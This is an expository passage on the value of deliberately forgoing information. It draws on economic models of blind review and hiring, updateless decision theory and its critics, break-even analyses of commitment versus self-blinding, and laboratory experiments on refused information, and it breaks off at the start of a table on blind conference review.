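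By the time an editor reads a paper, the author has already done the work, so the editor has no reason to think about incentives. She accepts the paper if it seems more likely to be good than bad. Because her impression of the paper can be wrong, she also considers the author's ability, and is more lenient with able authors than with less able ones. Authors foresee this, so an able author can work less, and a less able one may give up.

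If the editor could commit to a policy, she would vary her standard with the author's ability less than she does under informed review. At her usual cut-off she is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so a slight change in the standard barely lowers the quality of what she accepts, but it can lead authors to work harder. She would be somewhat stricter with able authors and somewhat more lenient with the others. She would not normally treat them identically, as blind review forces her to do, because ability still helps her to pick good papers.

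For example, suppose the editor's impression of a paper is a grade:

| Paper | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Bad | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Half of the authors are able. Effort raises an able author's chance of writing a good paper from 85 to 90 per cent, and a less able author's from 15 to 40 per cent. It reduces an able author's payoff by 4 and a less able author's by 35, while acceptance adds 400 for either. The editor gains 100 from accepting a good paper and loses 100 from accepting a bad one.

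| Regime | Accepted from able authors | Accepted from less able authors | Who makes an effort | Editor's average per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Everything | Nothing | Nobody | 35 |
| Blind | A and B | A and B | Everybody | 41 |
| Committed | A, B and half of C | A and half of B | Everybody | 43 |

Under informed review, even a C paper from an able author is 53 per cent likely to be good, so he gets in without trying. An A paper from a less able author who hasn't tried is only 41 per cent likely to be good, so the editor rejects it. He wouldn't try even if she accepted his A papers, because the effort would then gain him only 30, less than the 35 he would lose by making it. He would try if she also accepted enough of his B papers, but she can't promise this, because they are more likely to be bad than good even when he tries.

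Blind review does worse under other conditions. If acceptance is worth only 150, nobody makes an effort under either regime, and informed review yields 35 while blind review yields 20. If only 5 per cent of authors are able, a blind editor accepts nothing, while an informed one averages 3.5 from the able authors.

Both changes agree with the general results. Taylor and Yildirim find that the evaluator prefers blind review when more of the agents are able, when acceptance is worth more to them, or when her impression of quality is precise. She prefers informed review in the opposite conditions. A precise impression makes effort more visible and leaves less for the author's record to add. Droege's later model, in *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (2019), has an evaluator who is biased against one group of applicants choose between informed and blind auditions.

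### A firm that attracts weaker managers by knowing more

In these examples, information changes how hard somebody works, but it can also change who applies for a job. In *Ignorance Is Bliss*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) model a firm that needs a manager for a project that pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Each candidate knows his own chance of success, $\theta$, but the firm doesn't. The firm offers a wage, paid only if the project succeeds, and everyone who expects to gain from the job applies. The firm hires one applicant at random, and he reports his $\theta$. The firm then receives a private signal about whether the project will succeed, which is wrong with probability $q$, and decides whether to invest. Investing costs the firm $k$ and the manager $c$.

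After a good signal, the firm wants to invest even if the manager is fairly weak. Weak candidates foresee this and apply, since they will bear the cost $c$ only when the project looks promising. The firm would like to deter them by promising to scrap their projects whatever the signal, but it wouldn't keep the promise after a good signal. Nobody outside the firm can verify the signal, so a contract can't enforce the promise either.

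Feng and colleagues concentrate on equilibria in which managers report their ability truthfully. The wage is then $c/(k+c)$, and only candidates above

$$\theta_1 = \frac{q(k+c)}{(1-q)(1-k-c)+q(k+c)}$$

apply. This cut-off rises with $q$, so a noisier signal keeps out more of the weak candidates. The table below applies their formulas to costs of $k = c = 0.24$ and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

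| Chance that the signal is wrong | Cut-off for applicants | Firm's average value |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 0.130 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.119 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.109 |
| 40% | 38% | 0.113 |
| 50%, so it carries no information | 48% | 0.130 |

With an almost perfect signal, the firm invests well but hires from everybody. With a useless signal, it hires from a good pool but can't tell which projects will succeed. With a signal in between, it hires from a middling pool, makes middling decisions, and does worse than at either extreme. Feng and colleagues prove that when abilities are evenly spread, extra noise hurts a firm whose signal is precise but helps one whose signal is already very noisy. The clue about the coin, by contrast, became more useful as it became more accurate, until the agent stopped signing.

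The two extremes tie in this table because abilities are spread evenly. Feng and colleagues also consider pools in which weak or strong candidates are more common, with costs of 0.15 each. Leaving out any cost of producing the signal, their formulas give the following values:

| Pool of candidates | No information | Almost perfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 0.158 | 0.117 |
| Evenly spread | 0.175 | 0.175 |
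| Mostly strong | 0.232 | 0.263 |

If the signal errs towards bad news, a good signal is more convincing, so the firm invests in weaker managers when it gets one. With the costs in the first table, the firm turns away candidates below 24 per cent if the signal is wrong a quarter of the time in either direction. The cut-off falls to 18 per cent if the signal is bad for 35 per cent of successes and good for only 15 per cent of failures.

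Feng and colleagues then hold the wage fixed and consider a firm that can commit to an investment policy. To get the best pool, the firm promises to invest in every manager whose chance of success is above $k+c$ and in nobody else, whatever the signal. A firm with no information does the same, so if only the pool matters, a firm can do as well by staying uninformed as by committing. But Feng and colleagues point out that this policy doesn't necessarily maximize the firm's value, and they don't calculate the most that a committed firm could earn.

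### Whether the motive to blur survives commitment

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) makes this comparison in full for a different problem. A company's headquarters must choose the capacity of a new product line. The right capacity depends on local conditions, which only the regional manager knows, and on future demand, which neither knows. Headquarters can commission a study of demand, and both sides see its report. The manager then advises headquarters, which chooses a capacity before demand is known.

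The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. The *conflict* is the difference between their preferred capacities. Good news about demand increases the conflict and gives the manager more reason to exaggerate, so headquarters learns less from her about local conditions.

Suppose local conditions lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let $\mu$ be the expected conflict after the study's report. The manager can't credibly state an exact value, but she can say which of several ranges it lies in. She can distinguish $j$ ranges only if

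$$\mu < \frac{1}{2j(j-1)},$$

so she can distinguish two if $\mu$ is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24. With two or more ranges, headquarters' average squared error about local conditions is

$$\frac{1}{12j^2}+\frac{j^2-1}{3}\mu^2.$$

In Jain and Roy's main example, the conflict is 0.0249 if demand is weak, 0.26 if it is strong, and 0.08 on average. Without a study, the manager can distinguish three ranges. If a study reveals demand exactly, she can distinguish five ranges when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The best study is deliberately vague and gives one of two reports. One report leaves an expected conflict of about 0.027 and lets her distinguish four ranges, and the other leaves about 0.146 and lets her distinguish two.

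Headquarters gets a poorer forecast from the vague study but better advice, and the advice matters more here. The losses in the table come from Jain and Roy's formulas. Each is 1,000 times the average squared distance from the capacity that headquarters would choose if it knew everything.

| How headquarters uses the advice | No study | Best vague study | Demand fully revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
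| Decides after hearing it | 27.3 | 24.3 | 25.9 |
| Commits to a rule in advance | 6.7 | No vague study beats having none | 10.8 |

With commitment, headquarters announces in advance what capacity it will choose for each thing the manager might say. The best rule lets the manager choose any capacity up to a ceiling, and it leaves her less freedom as the expected conflict grows. She no longer has to convince anybody, so it doesn't matter how many ranges she can credibly distinguish. Jain and Roy conclude that there is then no motive for keeping both reports vague. In their example, commitment reduces the loss by 72 per cent compared with the best vague study.

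Even a headquarters that can commit may prefer to know nothing about demand. With a ceiling, the loss from a conflict of size $\mu$ is $\mu^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}\mu^3$ when $\mu$ is at most one half. At small values this grows roughly with the square of the conflict, so a mixture of very small and fairly large conflicts produces a larger average loss than a constant conflict in between. In the example, full revelation would give headquarters a perfect forecast but raise its loss under commitment from 6.7 to 10.8.

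This is consistent with the earlier result that information can't hurt an agent that can commit, because here the manager sees the study too. Headquarters can commit to ignoring the study, but it can't stop the study from changing what the manager wants. If only headquarters learned about demand, it could use the same rule as before, so learning couldn't hurt it. Jain and Roy leave the combination of private data and a committed rule to future work.

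Whether a committed headquarters should run a study depends on the two levels of conflict, $L$ for weak demand and $H$ for strong, and on a number $c$ that measures how much demand matters to its own choice of capacity relative to the conflict. When $H$ is at most one half, the conditions are:

| Condition | Best study under commitment |
|---|---|
| $H \le (1-c)/4$ | None |
| $8L + 4H \ge 3(1-c)$ | Reveal demand fully |
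| Otherwise, average conflict at most $\tfrac{3}{8}(1-c) - \tfrac{1}{2}H$ | None |
| Otherwise, average conflict above that level | One report certifies strong demand, the other leaves it uncertain |

Some vagueness therefore remains in the last case, but only in one of the two reports. In the main example, $c$ is 0.1 and the critical average conflict is 0.2075. A committed headquarters would want a study only if strong demand were at least about 78 per cent likely, but it is only 23 per cent likely.

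If headquarters can't commit to a rule, it can still make the report less detailed without losing its forecast. It keeps the detailed data and shows the manager only a coarse summary, like the firm that showed the coin to its betting office but hid it from its signing office. Jain and Roy show that the manager's advice then depends only on what she has seen. Headquarters must commit to the format of the summary before it sees the data, but it doesn't have to commit to a choice of capacity.

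The gains from vagueness are much smaller than the gains from commitment. In a second example with a narrower range of conflict, the loss is 23.72 with full revelation, 23.71 with the best vague study and 23.66 when headquarters keeps the data to itself. Commitment reduces it to 6.10. Across a wide grid of cases with $c = 0.1$, Jain and Roy find that partial revelation is best in about 38 per cent of cases. Studies in which both reports are vague are best in only about 7 per cent, and they reduce the loss by at most about 10 per cent. The results without commitment all assume that the manager says as much as she credibly can after each report the study uses. If she gave uninformative advice, which is always another equilibrium, the vague study would lose its advantage.

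The best study also changes if the two sides communicate through a neutral mediator who recommends a capacity. Full revelation is then always optimal, although headquarters can still ignore the recommendation.

### Other uses of the information, and real predictors

Most of these models give the information only one use. In Jain and Roy's study it has two, since it affects the manager's advice and also improves the forecast. The vague report therefore makes the forecast somewhat less accurate unless headquarters keeps the data. An employer who knows a worker's ability could also use it to decide on his training, duties and pay. In the numerical example, seeing only the result is worth 37 more to her than learning his ability. If knowing his ability would improve these other decisions by more than 37, she should learn it, even though he will then stop trying. An employer who could commit to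 a policy would get both his effort and the other gains.

The models also replace the predictor of the earlier cases with people who respond to incentives. Authors work out what an editor in her position will want to do, but they don't forecast how this editor will treat a particular paper. If she secretly applied an unusual standard one afternoon, it wouldn't affect how the authors wrote their papers, because they would already have finished them. In transparent Newcomb, by contrast, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time would probably have foreseen her departure from habit.

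This difference affects whether blinding works for a causal agent. The employer who sees only a failure dismisses the worker because a replacement is worth more to her at that moment. Her ignorance has changed which action serves her interests, so the worker can believe her threat of dismissal. In the coin case, a causal agent still refuses to sign, because ignorance doesn't change what it wants to do once the predictor has made her forecast.

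## Whether the better policy can be committed to

The smoker, the employer and the editor would each gain from a commitment, but each would abandon it when the time came to act. Some decision theorists blame the way such agents choose. They think a better reasoner would carry out the best policy without a contract or physical restraint, so it would not need to blind itself. Their critics doubt that any reasoner can tell in advance which policy is best.

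### Choosing by the prior

Under *updateless decision theory*, an agent follows the policy that was best according to its *prior*, meaning its beliefs before it observed anything. Wei Dai proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which treats the agent as a program that receives an input, consisting of its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The program compares the consequences of each output it could return on that input, including the consequences in any situation where somebody predicts that output. It still considers possibilities that the input rules out, unless its output makes no difference to them.

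Dai's first example is the coin case, with the same stakes. The agent can see that the coin fell tails, but it signs anyway because it still counts what its policy would earn on heads.

An updateless agent still uses what it sees. In another of Dai's examples, an agent watches someone draw ten balls from an urn holding five red and five white, and before each draw it states a probability of red. Each draw is scored as the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the colour that came up. The best policy is to state the share of red balls remaining, as an ordinary Bayesian would. This policy scores about −7.98 in total, whatever the order of the draws. An agent that blinded itself to the draws would do best to answer one half every time and would score −10, about two points lower.

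In the 2009 version, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalizes a later version that chooses the whole policy first. For every mapping $f$ from inputs to outputs, the agent calculates

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where $E$ is a way the world might unfold, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f,E)$ is the weight the agent gives to $E$ if it implements $f$. It finds the best mapping, $f^*$, and on receiving input $X$ it returns $f^*(X)$. Choosing the whole mapping helps when the answers have to fit together. Suppose a predictor pays 100 dollars to an agent that would sign on exactly one side of the coin. An agent that considers only tails can't tell whether to sign until it knows what it would do on heads.

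$EU(f)$ is the agent's own ex ante estimate of a policy's value. If the estimates are right, the agent gets $V_{\text{policy}}$, the most any commitment could give it.

### Whether such an agent needs to stay ignorant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop functional decision theory, holds that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, unless another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something. An updateless agent responds to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted, so learning something can't make it act against that earlier self's wishes.

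According to a related argument, a negative value of information is a sign of a fault that the agent can repair. If an agent expects to do worse by looking, it must respond badly to some observation. It should find that response and change it, with a commitment if necessary. At worst, it can do what it would have done without looking. In the coin case with ten side bets, an uncommitted agent expects 4,450 dollars less from looking than from blinding itself, and the faulty response is refusing to sign on tails. Once it changes that response, it expects 500 dollars more from looking.

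Martín Soto, who has studied updateless agents that are uncertain about mathematics, agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. He objects that it must still decide in advance which of its actions should depend on what it learns, relying on a prior that may be wrong. The more its actions respond to the facts, the better it can adapt to them, but the more easily others can exploit its responses. Soto sees no rule for balancing adaptability against this risk that would suit every prior.

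The agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If it sees tails and only then considers whether its signature should depend on the coin, it will conclude that the signature should, because refusing saves 100 dollars. If it decides without relying on what it has seen, it is again choosing by its prior.

Soto concedes that an agent that knew exactly which situations it would face could plan for each one, using a fact in one decision and ignoring it in another. In practice, an agent often doesn't know what situations are coming, or even what there is to learn.

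Both remedies can fail if the agent's prior is wrong. If the coin is fair but the agent's prior gives heads a probability below 1 in 101, signing looks like a losing bet. The agent then refuses whether it commits to a policy or blinds itself, and either way it forgoes an expected 4,950 dollars.

But a wrong prior can make commitment worse than blinding. Suppose the predictor watches one of the ten side bets and pays on heads only if the agent would sign on tails and would also ignore the coin in that bet. An agent that believes using the coin is harmless in all ten bets commits to signing and to using the coin in every bet. It wins 1,000 dollars from the bets but loses 50 on average from signing, which leaves 950. A blinded agent that signs gets 5,450. The best policy is to sign, guess in the watched bet and use the coin in the other nine, which is worth 5,900. The best commitment still beats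 blinding, as the inequality requires, but the agent didn't find it because its prior was wrong.

Commitment is sure to beat blinding if the agent's estimate of every policy's value is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ is less than the collateral loss. The agent may overrate the policy it chooses by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by $\varepsilon$, so its choice is worth at least $V_{\text{policy}} - 2\varepsilon$. With ten harmless side bets, errors of less than 250 dollars can't reverse the ranking, but the agent that missed the watched bet overrated its policy by 5,000 dollars.

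### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

An agent's prior may omit a possibility that matters because the agent had not conceived of it when it committed to a policy. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider what the agent should do when it later thinks of that possibility. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original policy. An *open-minded* agent works out what probability it should have given the possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best under that revised prior.

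Suppose that, before it has thought of impostors, the agent in the impostor case commits to signing every form. If it stays closed-minded, it keeps signing every form and its policy is worth 2,960 dollars. If it is open-minded, it decides that it should have given impostors a probability of 0.2, and then signs only genuine forms. If it decides this before any form arrives, its policy is worth 3,960 dollars. It still signs a genuine form on tails, because the revised prior gives heads as much weight as before.

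The weakness of open-mindedness is that other people can take advantage of it. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. One driver, Alice, faces a predictor who moves first but has already forecast how she will respond. If she would keep going whatever he did, he swerves. Alice then learns of another possibility, a reckless driver who never swerves. With invented payoffs, her options are as follows:

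| Alice's response if the other driver keeps going | Against the predictor | Against a reckless driver | Average if 30% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 100 | −1,000 | −230 |
| Swerve | −100 | −100 | −100 |

If Alice thinks she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 30 per cent, she does better by swerving. But suppose the idea of a reckless driver occurs to her only when she sees someone keep going. The predictor can then keep going, knowing that this will make her think of reckless drivers and swerve. She then gets −100 against him instead of 100.

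Macé and colleagues also define a version that avoids this trap, in which an agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would let others exploit it. Alice would then keep going and average −230. They show that an agent can't always be both unexploitable and ex ante optimal, and they prefer optimality. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) describes how agents may race to commit before learning of one another's commitments, asked what their proposal achieves if a threat can still work by making the victim aware of it. Macé and colleagues replied that the victim would have made the same choice had it known of the possibility from the start, so it is no worse off than in that case, and it no longer has to fear thinking further.

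Open-mindedness answers part of Soto's objection. If the agent in the watched-bet example had never imagined that a predictor might watch a bet, and the idea occurs to it before that bet, it can revise its policy and guess. It gets the full 5,900 dollars if the predictor foresees this. But if it had already considered the idea and dismissed it as a one-in-a-million chance, it has nothing new to become aware of, so its policy stays the same. It also gains nothing if the idea occurs to it after the bet.

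The proposal also needs a way to set the revised prior. Macé and colleagues leave that to a separate theory, and they hope to extend their approach to agents that discover better principles for choosing priors. Soto thinks the original difficulty remains because the agent still relies on a fallible prior to decide how open to be. A defender of open-mindedness can reply that an agent with a specific reason to expect harm from staying open can close its mind for that reason, and that without such a reason it has no grounds for expecting harm. One possible reason, which Macé and colleagues mention, is that others may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate and therefore easier to believe. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the open-minded approach.

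### How commitments and blindfolds fail

Even an agent that has found the best policy may fail to carry it out, or fail to convince anyone that it will. The table gives the totals for the coin case with ten side bets:

| What happens | Total |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps its commitment and the predictor believes it | 5,950 |
| The agent breaks its commitment, as the predictor foresaw | 1,000 |
| The agent keeps its commitment but the predictor doesn't believe it | 950 |
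| The agent stays blind until every decision is over | 5,450 |
| The agent learns how the coin fell before deciding, as the predictor foresaw | 1,000 |

If the agent could break its commitment without the predictor foreseeing this, the agent would save the 100 dollars on tails and average 6,000. A predictor who can't see inside the agent therefore has good reason to doubt its promise.

Commitments with exceptions are especially hard to believe. An agent that promises to sign every form except those from impostors can refuse a genuine form and claim that it seemed to come from an impostor. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* models observers deciding whether to trust someone whose excuse may be false. If they doubt a person's loyalty, they may demand a display of it that requires sacrifice, even when the person claims a legitimate excuse. If the predictor in the impostor case likewise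 paid only agents that sign everything, commitment would do no better than blinding.

Policies can also be too long to write down. "Don't open the letter" is a complete instruction, but a letter that answered 30 yes-or-no questions could have more than a billion different contents, and a full policy would need a response to each. The agent has to use a general rule, which may give a bad result in a case the agent never considered. If the rule is bad, a firm commitment to it is worse than a weak one. Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

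Blinding is simpler, but it may not last. Even an agent that stops every leak can later decide to look, as the smoker was tempted to do at the party. Unless the agent destroys the information or prevents anyone from collecting it, staying blind also requires some commitment, though only to the rule of not looking.

A blinded agent may also miss something urgent. Suppose the message about the coin has a 1 per cent chance of including a fire warning that would save the agent 50,000 dollars. Not reading the message then costs the agent another 500 dollars on average, which doubles the collateral loss in the case with ten side bets.

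### The break-even failure rate

These risks can be weighed against the collateral loss. Suppose a commitment fails with probability $f$, and that when it fails the agent gets only what it would have got by looking and deciding on the spot. The commitment is then worth $(1-f)V_{\text{policy}} + fV_{\text{look}}$. It beats perfectly reliable blinding if this exceeds $V_{\text{fixed}}$, which means that

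$$f < \frac{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{fixed}}}{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{look}}} = \frac{L}{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{look}}}.$$

The break-even failure rate is the collateral loss divided by the advantage of commitment over looking. With ten side bets, the collateral loss is 500 dollars and the advantage is 5,950 minus 1,000, or 4,950 dollars. The agent should commit if the chance that commitment fails is below about 10 per cent, and otherwise blind itself.

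| Case | Collateral loss | Advantage of commitment over looking | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | 10 | 979,010 | 0.001% |
| Coin, one side bet | 50 | 4,950 | 1% |
| Coin, ten side bets | 500 | 4,950 | 10% |
| Impostor | 1,000 | 3,960 | 25% |
| Coin, 50 side bets | 2,500 | 4,950 | 51% |

With $n$ side bets on the coin, up to 99, the threshold is $n/99$. With no side bets it is zero, so blinding is at least as good as any commitment that might fail. With 99 side bets it is 100 per cent, because blinding is then no better than looking.

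If a failed commitment leaves the agent with less than looking would, the threshold is lower. In general, the denominator is $V_{\text{policy}}$ minus whatever the agent gets on failure. A commitment that the agent keeps but nobody believes yields 950 dollars with ten side bets, so the threshold falls from 10.1 to 10.0 per cent. If failure meant losing 4,050 dollars, the threshold would be 5 per cent.

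If the blindfold can fail too, the agent can afford a less reliable commitment. Let $g$ be the probability that it learns how the coin fell before it makes any of its decisions, and suppose it then gets the payoff from looking. Commitment is better if

$$f < 1-(1-g)\,\frac{V_{\text{fixed}}-V_{\text{look}}}{V_{\text{policy}}-V_{\text{look}}}.$$

With ten side bets, a 10 per cent chance of a leak raises the threshold from about 10 per cent to 19 per cent. If the blindfold is reliable but the message may include the fire warning, the threshold is about 20 per cent.

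An agent can also give up part of a policy to make it safer. Suppose it suspects that the predictor is watching one of the ten side bets. Guessing in that bet costs 50 dollars for certain, while using the coin costs 5,000 if the suspicion is right. The agent should guess if it thinks the chance that the predictor is watching is more than 1 per cent. It can still use the coin in the other nine bets.

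### A partner who rewards not looking

Some people respond to whether an agent looked, not only to what it then did. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) observe in *Cooperate without looking* that we like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper, and are wary of one who first asks how long it is. They model this with the *envelope game*. In each round, a player receives a sealed envelope showing how much she could gain by cheating her partner, and she may open it before deciding whether to cooperate or cheat. Her partner sees whether she looked and what she did, then either ends the relationship or continues it.

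For example, suppose cooperation earns her 10 a round, and cheating earns her 20 in four rounds out of five and 300 in the fifth. If her partner continues, there is a 90 per cent chance of another round. These figures are invented, but they satisfy the conditions of the model, and its formulas give her the following expected totals:

| Her policy | Partner leaves if she looks | Partner leaves only if she cheats |
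|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 100 | 100 |
| Look, then cooperate whatever she saw | 10 | 100 |
| Look, then cheat only when the gain is 300 | 68 | 243 |
| Always cheat | 76 | 76 |

If her partner leaves when she looks, she gets 100 by cooperating without looking, but only 10 by looking and then ignoring what she saw. She cooperates in both cases. The difference comes entirely from her partner's response to the opened envelope, so a commitment to ignore its contents doesn't help her unless he believes it.

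Her partner has a reason to object to her looking. Suppose he gains 10 when she cooperates and loses 50 when she cheats. If he left only when she cheated, she would do best to look and wait for a gain of 300, and he would lose about 7 on average. If he leaves whenever she looks, she has a reason to cooperate without looking, and he can expect 100. Hoffman and colleagues show that this arrangement is an equilibrium if the relationship is worth at least as much to her as the average gain from cheating, here 76. An equilibrium in which she looks and always cooperates would require the relationship to be worth at least the largest gain, 300.

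Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, find similar behaviour when the players meet only once. The partner sees whether she has opened the envelope, and then either leaves, so that both get nothing, or lets her choose. Suppose cooperation gives each of them 10. Cheating gives her either nothing or 30, and when it gives her 30 it costs him 90. Their theorem then predicts what happens for each probability that cheating would gain her nothing:

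| Probability that cheating gains her nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 67% | He leaves whether or not she looks |
| 67% to 90% | She cooperates without looking |
| 90% or more | She looks, and cheats only when it gains her 30 |

At 80 per cent, a partner who let her choose after looking would lose 10 on average, so he leaves. If she hasn't looked, cheating would earn her only 6 on average, less than the 10 from cooperating, so he can trust her. Not looking changes her incentives, as it did for the employer who couldn't learn why a worker had failed.

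Yudkowsky's exception for agents that punish learning can therefore apply to opponents who aren't perverse. He argues that someone who punishes an agent merely for knowing something should lose by it. The partner does lose when he leaves somebody who would have cooperated anyway, but he can't tell her from somebody who would have cheated. If half of the people who look are committed to cooperating and the other half cheat when it pays, he breaks even by staying. If fewer than half are committed, he does better by leaving everyone who looks.

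Suppose the envelope's contents would also be worth 4 to her in an unrelated decision. She gets 10 if she doesn't look and only 4 if she does, however firmly she has privately resolved to cooperate. If she could prove to her partner that she would cooperate whatever she saw, she could look and get 14. She could also get 14 by having an assistant, like the machine in the Rain case, open the envelope and make the unrelated decision for her, if her partner could be sure that the assistant told her nothing.

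## Experiments on refused information and blind review

In the envelope game, not looking helps a player because her partner can see that she hasn't looked. In *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025) tested in a laboratory whether people understand this. They showed each pair of participants two games, one of which the pair would play. Each participant chose whether to learn, at no cost, which game it was, and their partner was told of that choice before play began. The players had common interests in both games in one environment and conflicting interests in both in another, while a third environment had one game of each kind. Participants recognised that refusing the information could lead a partner to cooperate more, and their refusals fitted the predictions for rational players.

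An invented pair of games shows how refusing information can help a player. If both players cooperate, each gets 10. A player can instead grab from the left or the right. Grabbing from the correct side, which differs between the two games, takes 16 from a cooperating partner, while grabbing from the wrong side gets nothing. A player who thinks the two games equally likely expects 8 from grabbing, so she cooperates. If she knew which game it was, she would grab. A partner who hears that she knows will therefore choose a safe option that gives each of them 4, which leaves her with 6 less than if she had refused the free information.

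### A bargainer who won't look

Poulsen and Roos (2009) measured what a refusal is worth in a bargaining game in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* Player A demands a share of 100 points, and then player B does the same. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what he asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. If B sees A's demand before making his own, A can ask for 99, because B does better to take 1 point than nothing. If B doesn't see it, an even split is the obvious outcome. B should therefore refuse to look, but only if A knows that he has refused. If A doesn't know, B should look and ask for exactly what is left.

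In the experiment, 254 participants in Copenhagen played 15 rounds with changing partners. When A could see B's choice, the share of B players who refused to look rose from under 40 per cent at the start to over 85 per cent by the end, and averaged 71 per cent. When A couldn't see the choice, the average was 18 per cent. B players were more likely to refuse if refusing had paid them well in earlier rounds.

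| Situation | A's average demand | B's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| A knows that B won't look | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| A knows that B will look | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| A doesn't know, and B doesn't look | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| A doesn't know, and B looks | 59.9 | 33.7 |
| B has no choice and always looks | 60.2 | 34.6 |

Looking at the demand was associated with B earning about 15 points less when A knew about it, and about 12 points more when A didn't. These differences may partly reflect who chose to look and when, since most of the visible looking happened in the early rounds. Comparing whole groups avoids that problem. Over all rounds, B players who could visibly refuse to see the demand averaged about 42 points, counting both refusals and looks, while those who always saw it averaged 34.6.

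The visible looker lost much less than the 49 points theory predicts, because A players didn't dare to ask for 99. Many B players turned down greedy demands even though it cost them money. Among those who always saw the demand, 32 per cent asked for more than the remaining 30 points when A demanded 70, and 70 per cent asked for more than the remaining 20 when A demanded 80. These players behaved somewhat as if they had committed to refusing an unfair split.

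B could not commit to a demand in any version of the game. If he could, and A believed him, he would do best to announce that he would demand 99 whatever A did, and A would do best to take the remaining point. B's best policy is therefore a fixed action, so the collateral loss is zero. But A can't infer from B's refusal to look which fixed action B will take, and in practice B got an even split by refusing.

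To create a collateral loss, the experimenters would have to give B another use for what he sees. Suppose he also won 10 points for correctly naming A's demand. He would always win them if he looked, but if he refused he could still guess 50 and be right about 90 per cent of the time, because A demanded exactly 50 that often after a visible refusal. He would therefore lose only about 1 point on average by refusing, since his refusal also makes A's demand easy to guess.

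Ignorance has worked less well when the same people interact repeatedly. Bruttel studied pairs who played a prisoner's dilemma for a limited number of rounds. In each round, a player gains by cheating, but both players do better if neither cheats than if both do. Cooperation usually drops towards the end of such games. Players could choose not to know when the game would end. Pairs without this knowledge avoided the late drop, but their cooperation declined faster in the middle of the game. The decline was worse when players didn't know that their partner had also wanted to remain ignorant.

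### An envelope that people would rather not be offered

An agent that blinds itself must also keep itself from looking later, as the smoker had to at the party. Roy-Chowdhury's *Temptation to Consume Information* (2023) measures how hard people find this. He offered 673 American adults a bonus of 4 dollars and told them that, for a minority, taking it would reduce a donation to charity by 15 dollars. Ninety-one per cent took the bonus. A day or two later, they could pay between 25 cents and a dollar to open a virtual envelope that would reveal whether they had reduced the donation. The information had no practical use, because they could no longer change anything.

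In the first session, participants ranked three arrangements for the second. The experimenter could create no envelope, offer them one, or open it automatically. Roy-Chowdhury classed people as tempted if they ranked no envelope first and completed a short, tedious task to confirm that they would rather not have the offer. By this test, 49 per cent were tempted. Of these, 43 per cent would also pay to keep that ranking. They could bid up to 50 cents, and those who bid anything offered a little over 20 cents on average.

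People might pay for such a commitment because they expect to give in, or because they expect to resist but find resisting unpleasant. To separate these motives, Roy-Chowdhury offered the envelope to half of the participants regardless of their rankings. Only about 3 per cent of the tempted people who received the offer opened the envelope. Giving in is therefore unlikely to explain all of the demand for commitment, and he concludes that the effort of self-control must play a significant role. Of the tempted people who explained in writing why they didn't want the offer, about half seemed to fear giving in and about half alluded to the effort of resisting.

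He measured that effort by how long people took to decide. Most tempted people still preferred being offered the envelope to having it opened automatically, and they took 13 seconds on average. The rest were indifferent between the two, which suggests that they expected to struggle or give in, and they took 18 seconds. Tempted people who took 10 seconds longer had bid about 70 per cent more for the commitment the day before.

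But time is an imperfect measure of self-control. The slowest groups, which took 22 and 26 seconds, had asked to keep their options open and may simply have been undecided. The price of opening the envelope may also have made it easier to leave closed.

Roy-Chowdhury also tested whether partial disclosure weakens the wish to stay ignorant. Some participants could avoid all the information. Others knew that they would learn whether their chance of having reduced the donation was zero or 20 per cent, and could avoid only the final answer. Among those who could avoid everything, 52 per cent wanted the envelope never to exist, compared with 46 per cent of the others. Roy-Chowdhury infers that unavoidable partial information weakens people's commitment to avoiding the rest.

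The evidence for this is weak. A gap of six percentage points could easily arise by chance in groups of about 300. Only one of the 13 possible rankings showed a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.02). If there were no real effects, 13 independent comparisons would produce at least one p-value that low about 23 per cent of the time.

The envelope had no other uses, so avoiding it caused no collateral loss. An agent that hides a useful observation and then has to resist looking at it suffers both the collateral loss and the strain of self-control.

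### Hiding authors' names from reviewers

A conference that hides authors' names from its reviewers may select weaker papers as a result. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, tested this at a 2020 computational neuroscience conference. Uchida randomly assigned each of the 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, and each of the 657 submissions to two reviewers of each kind. Reviewers read an abstract and a two-page summary, not the full paper, and scored each submission from 1 to 10.

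| Group with lower scores | Gap with names shown | Gap with names hidden | p-value for the change, adjusted for four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
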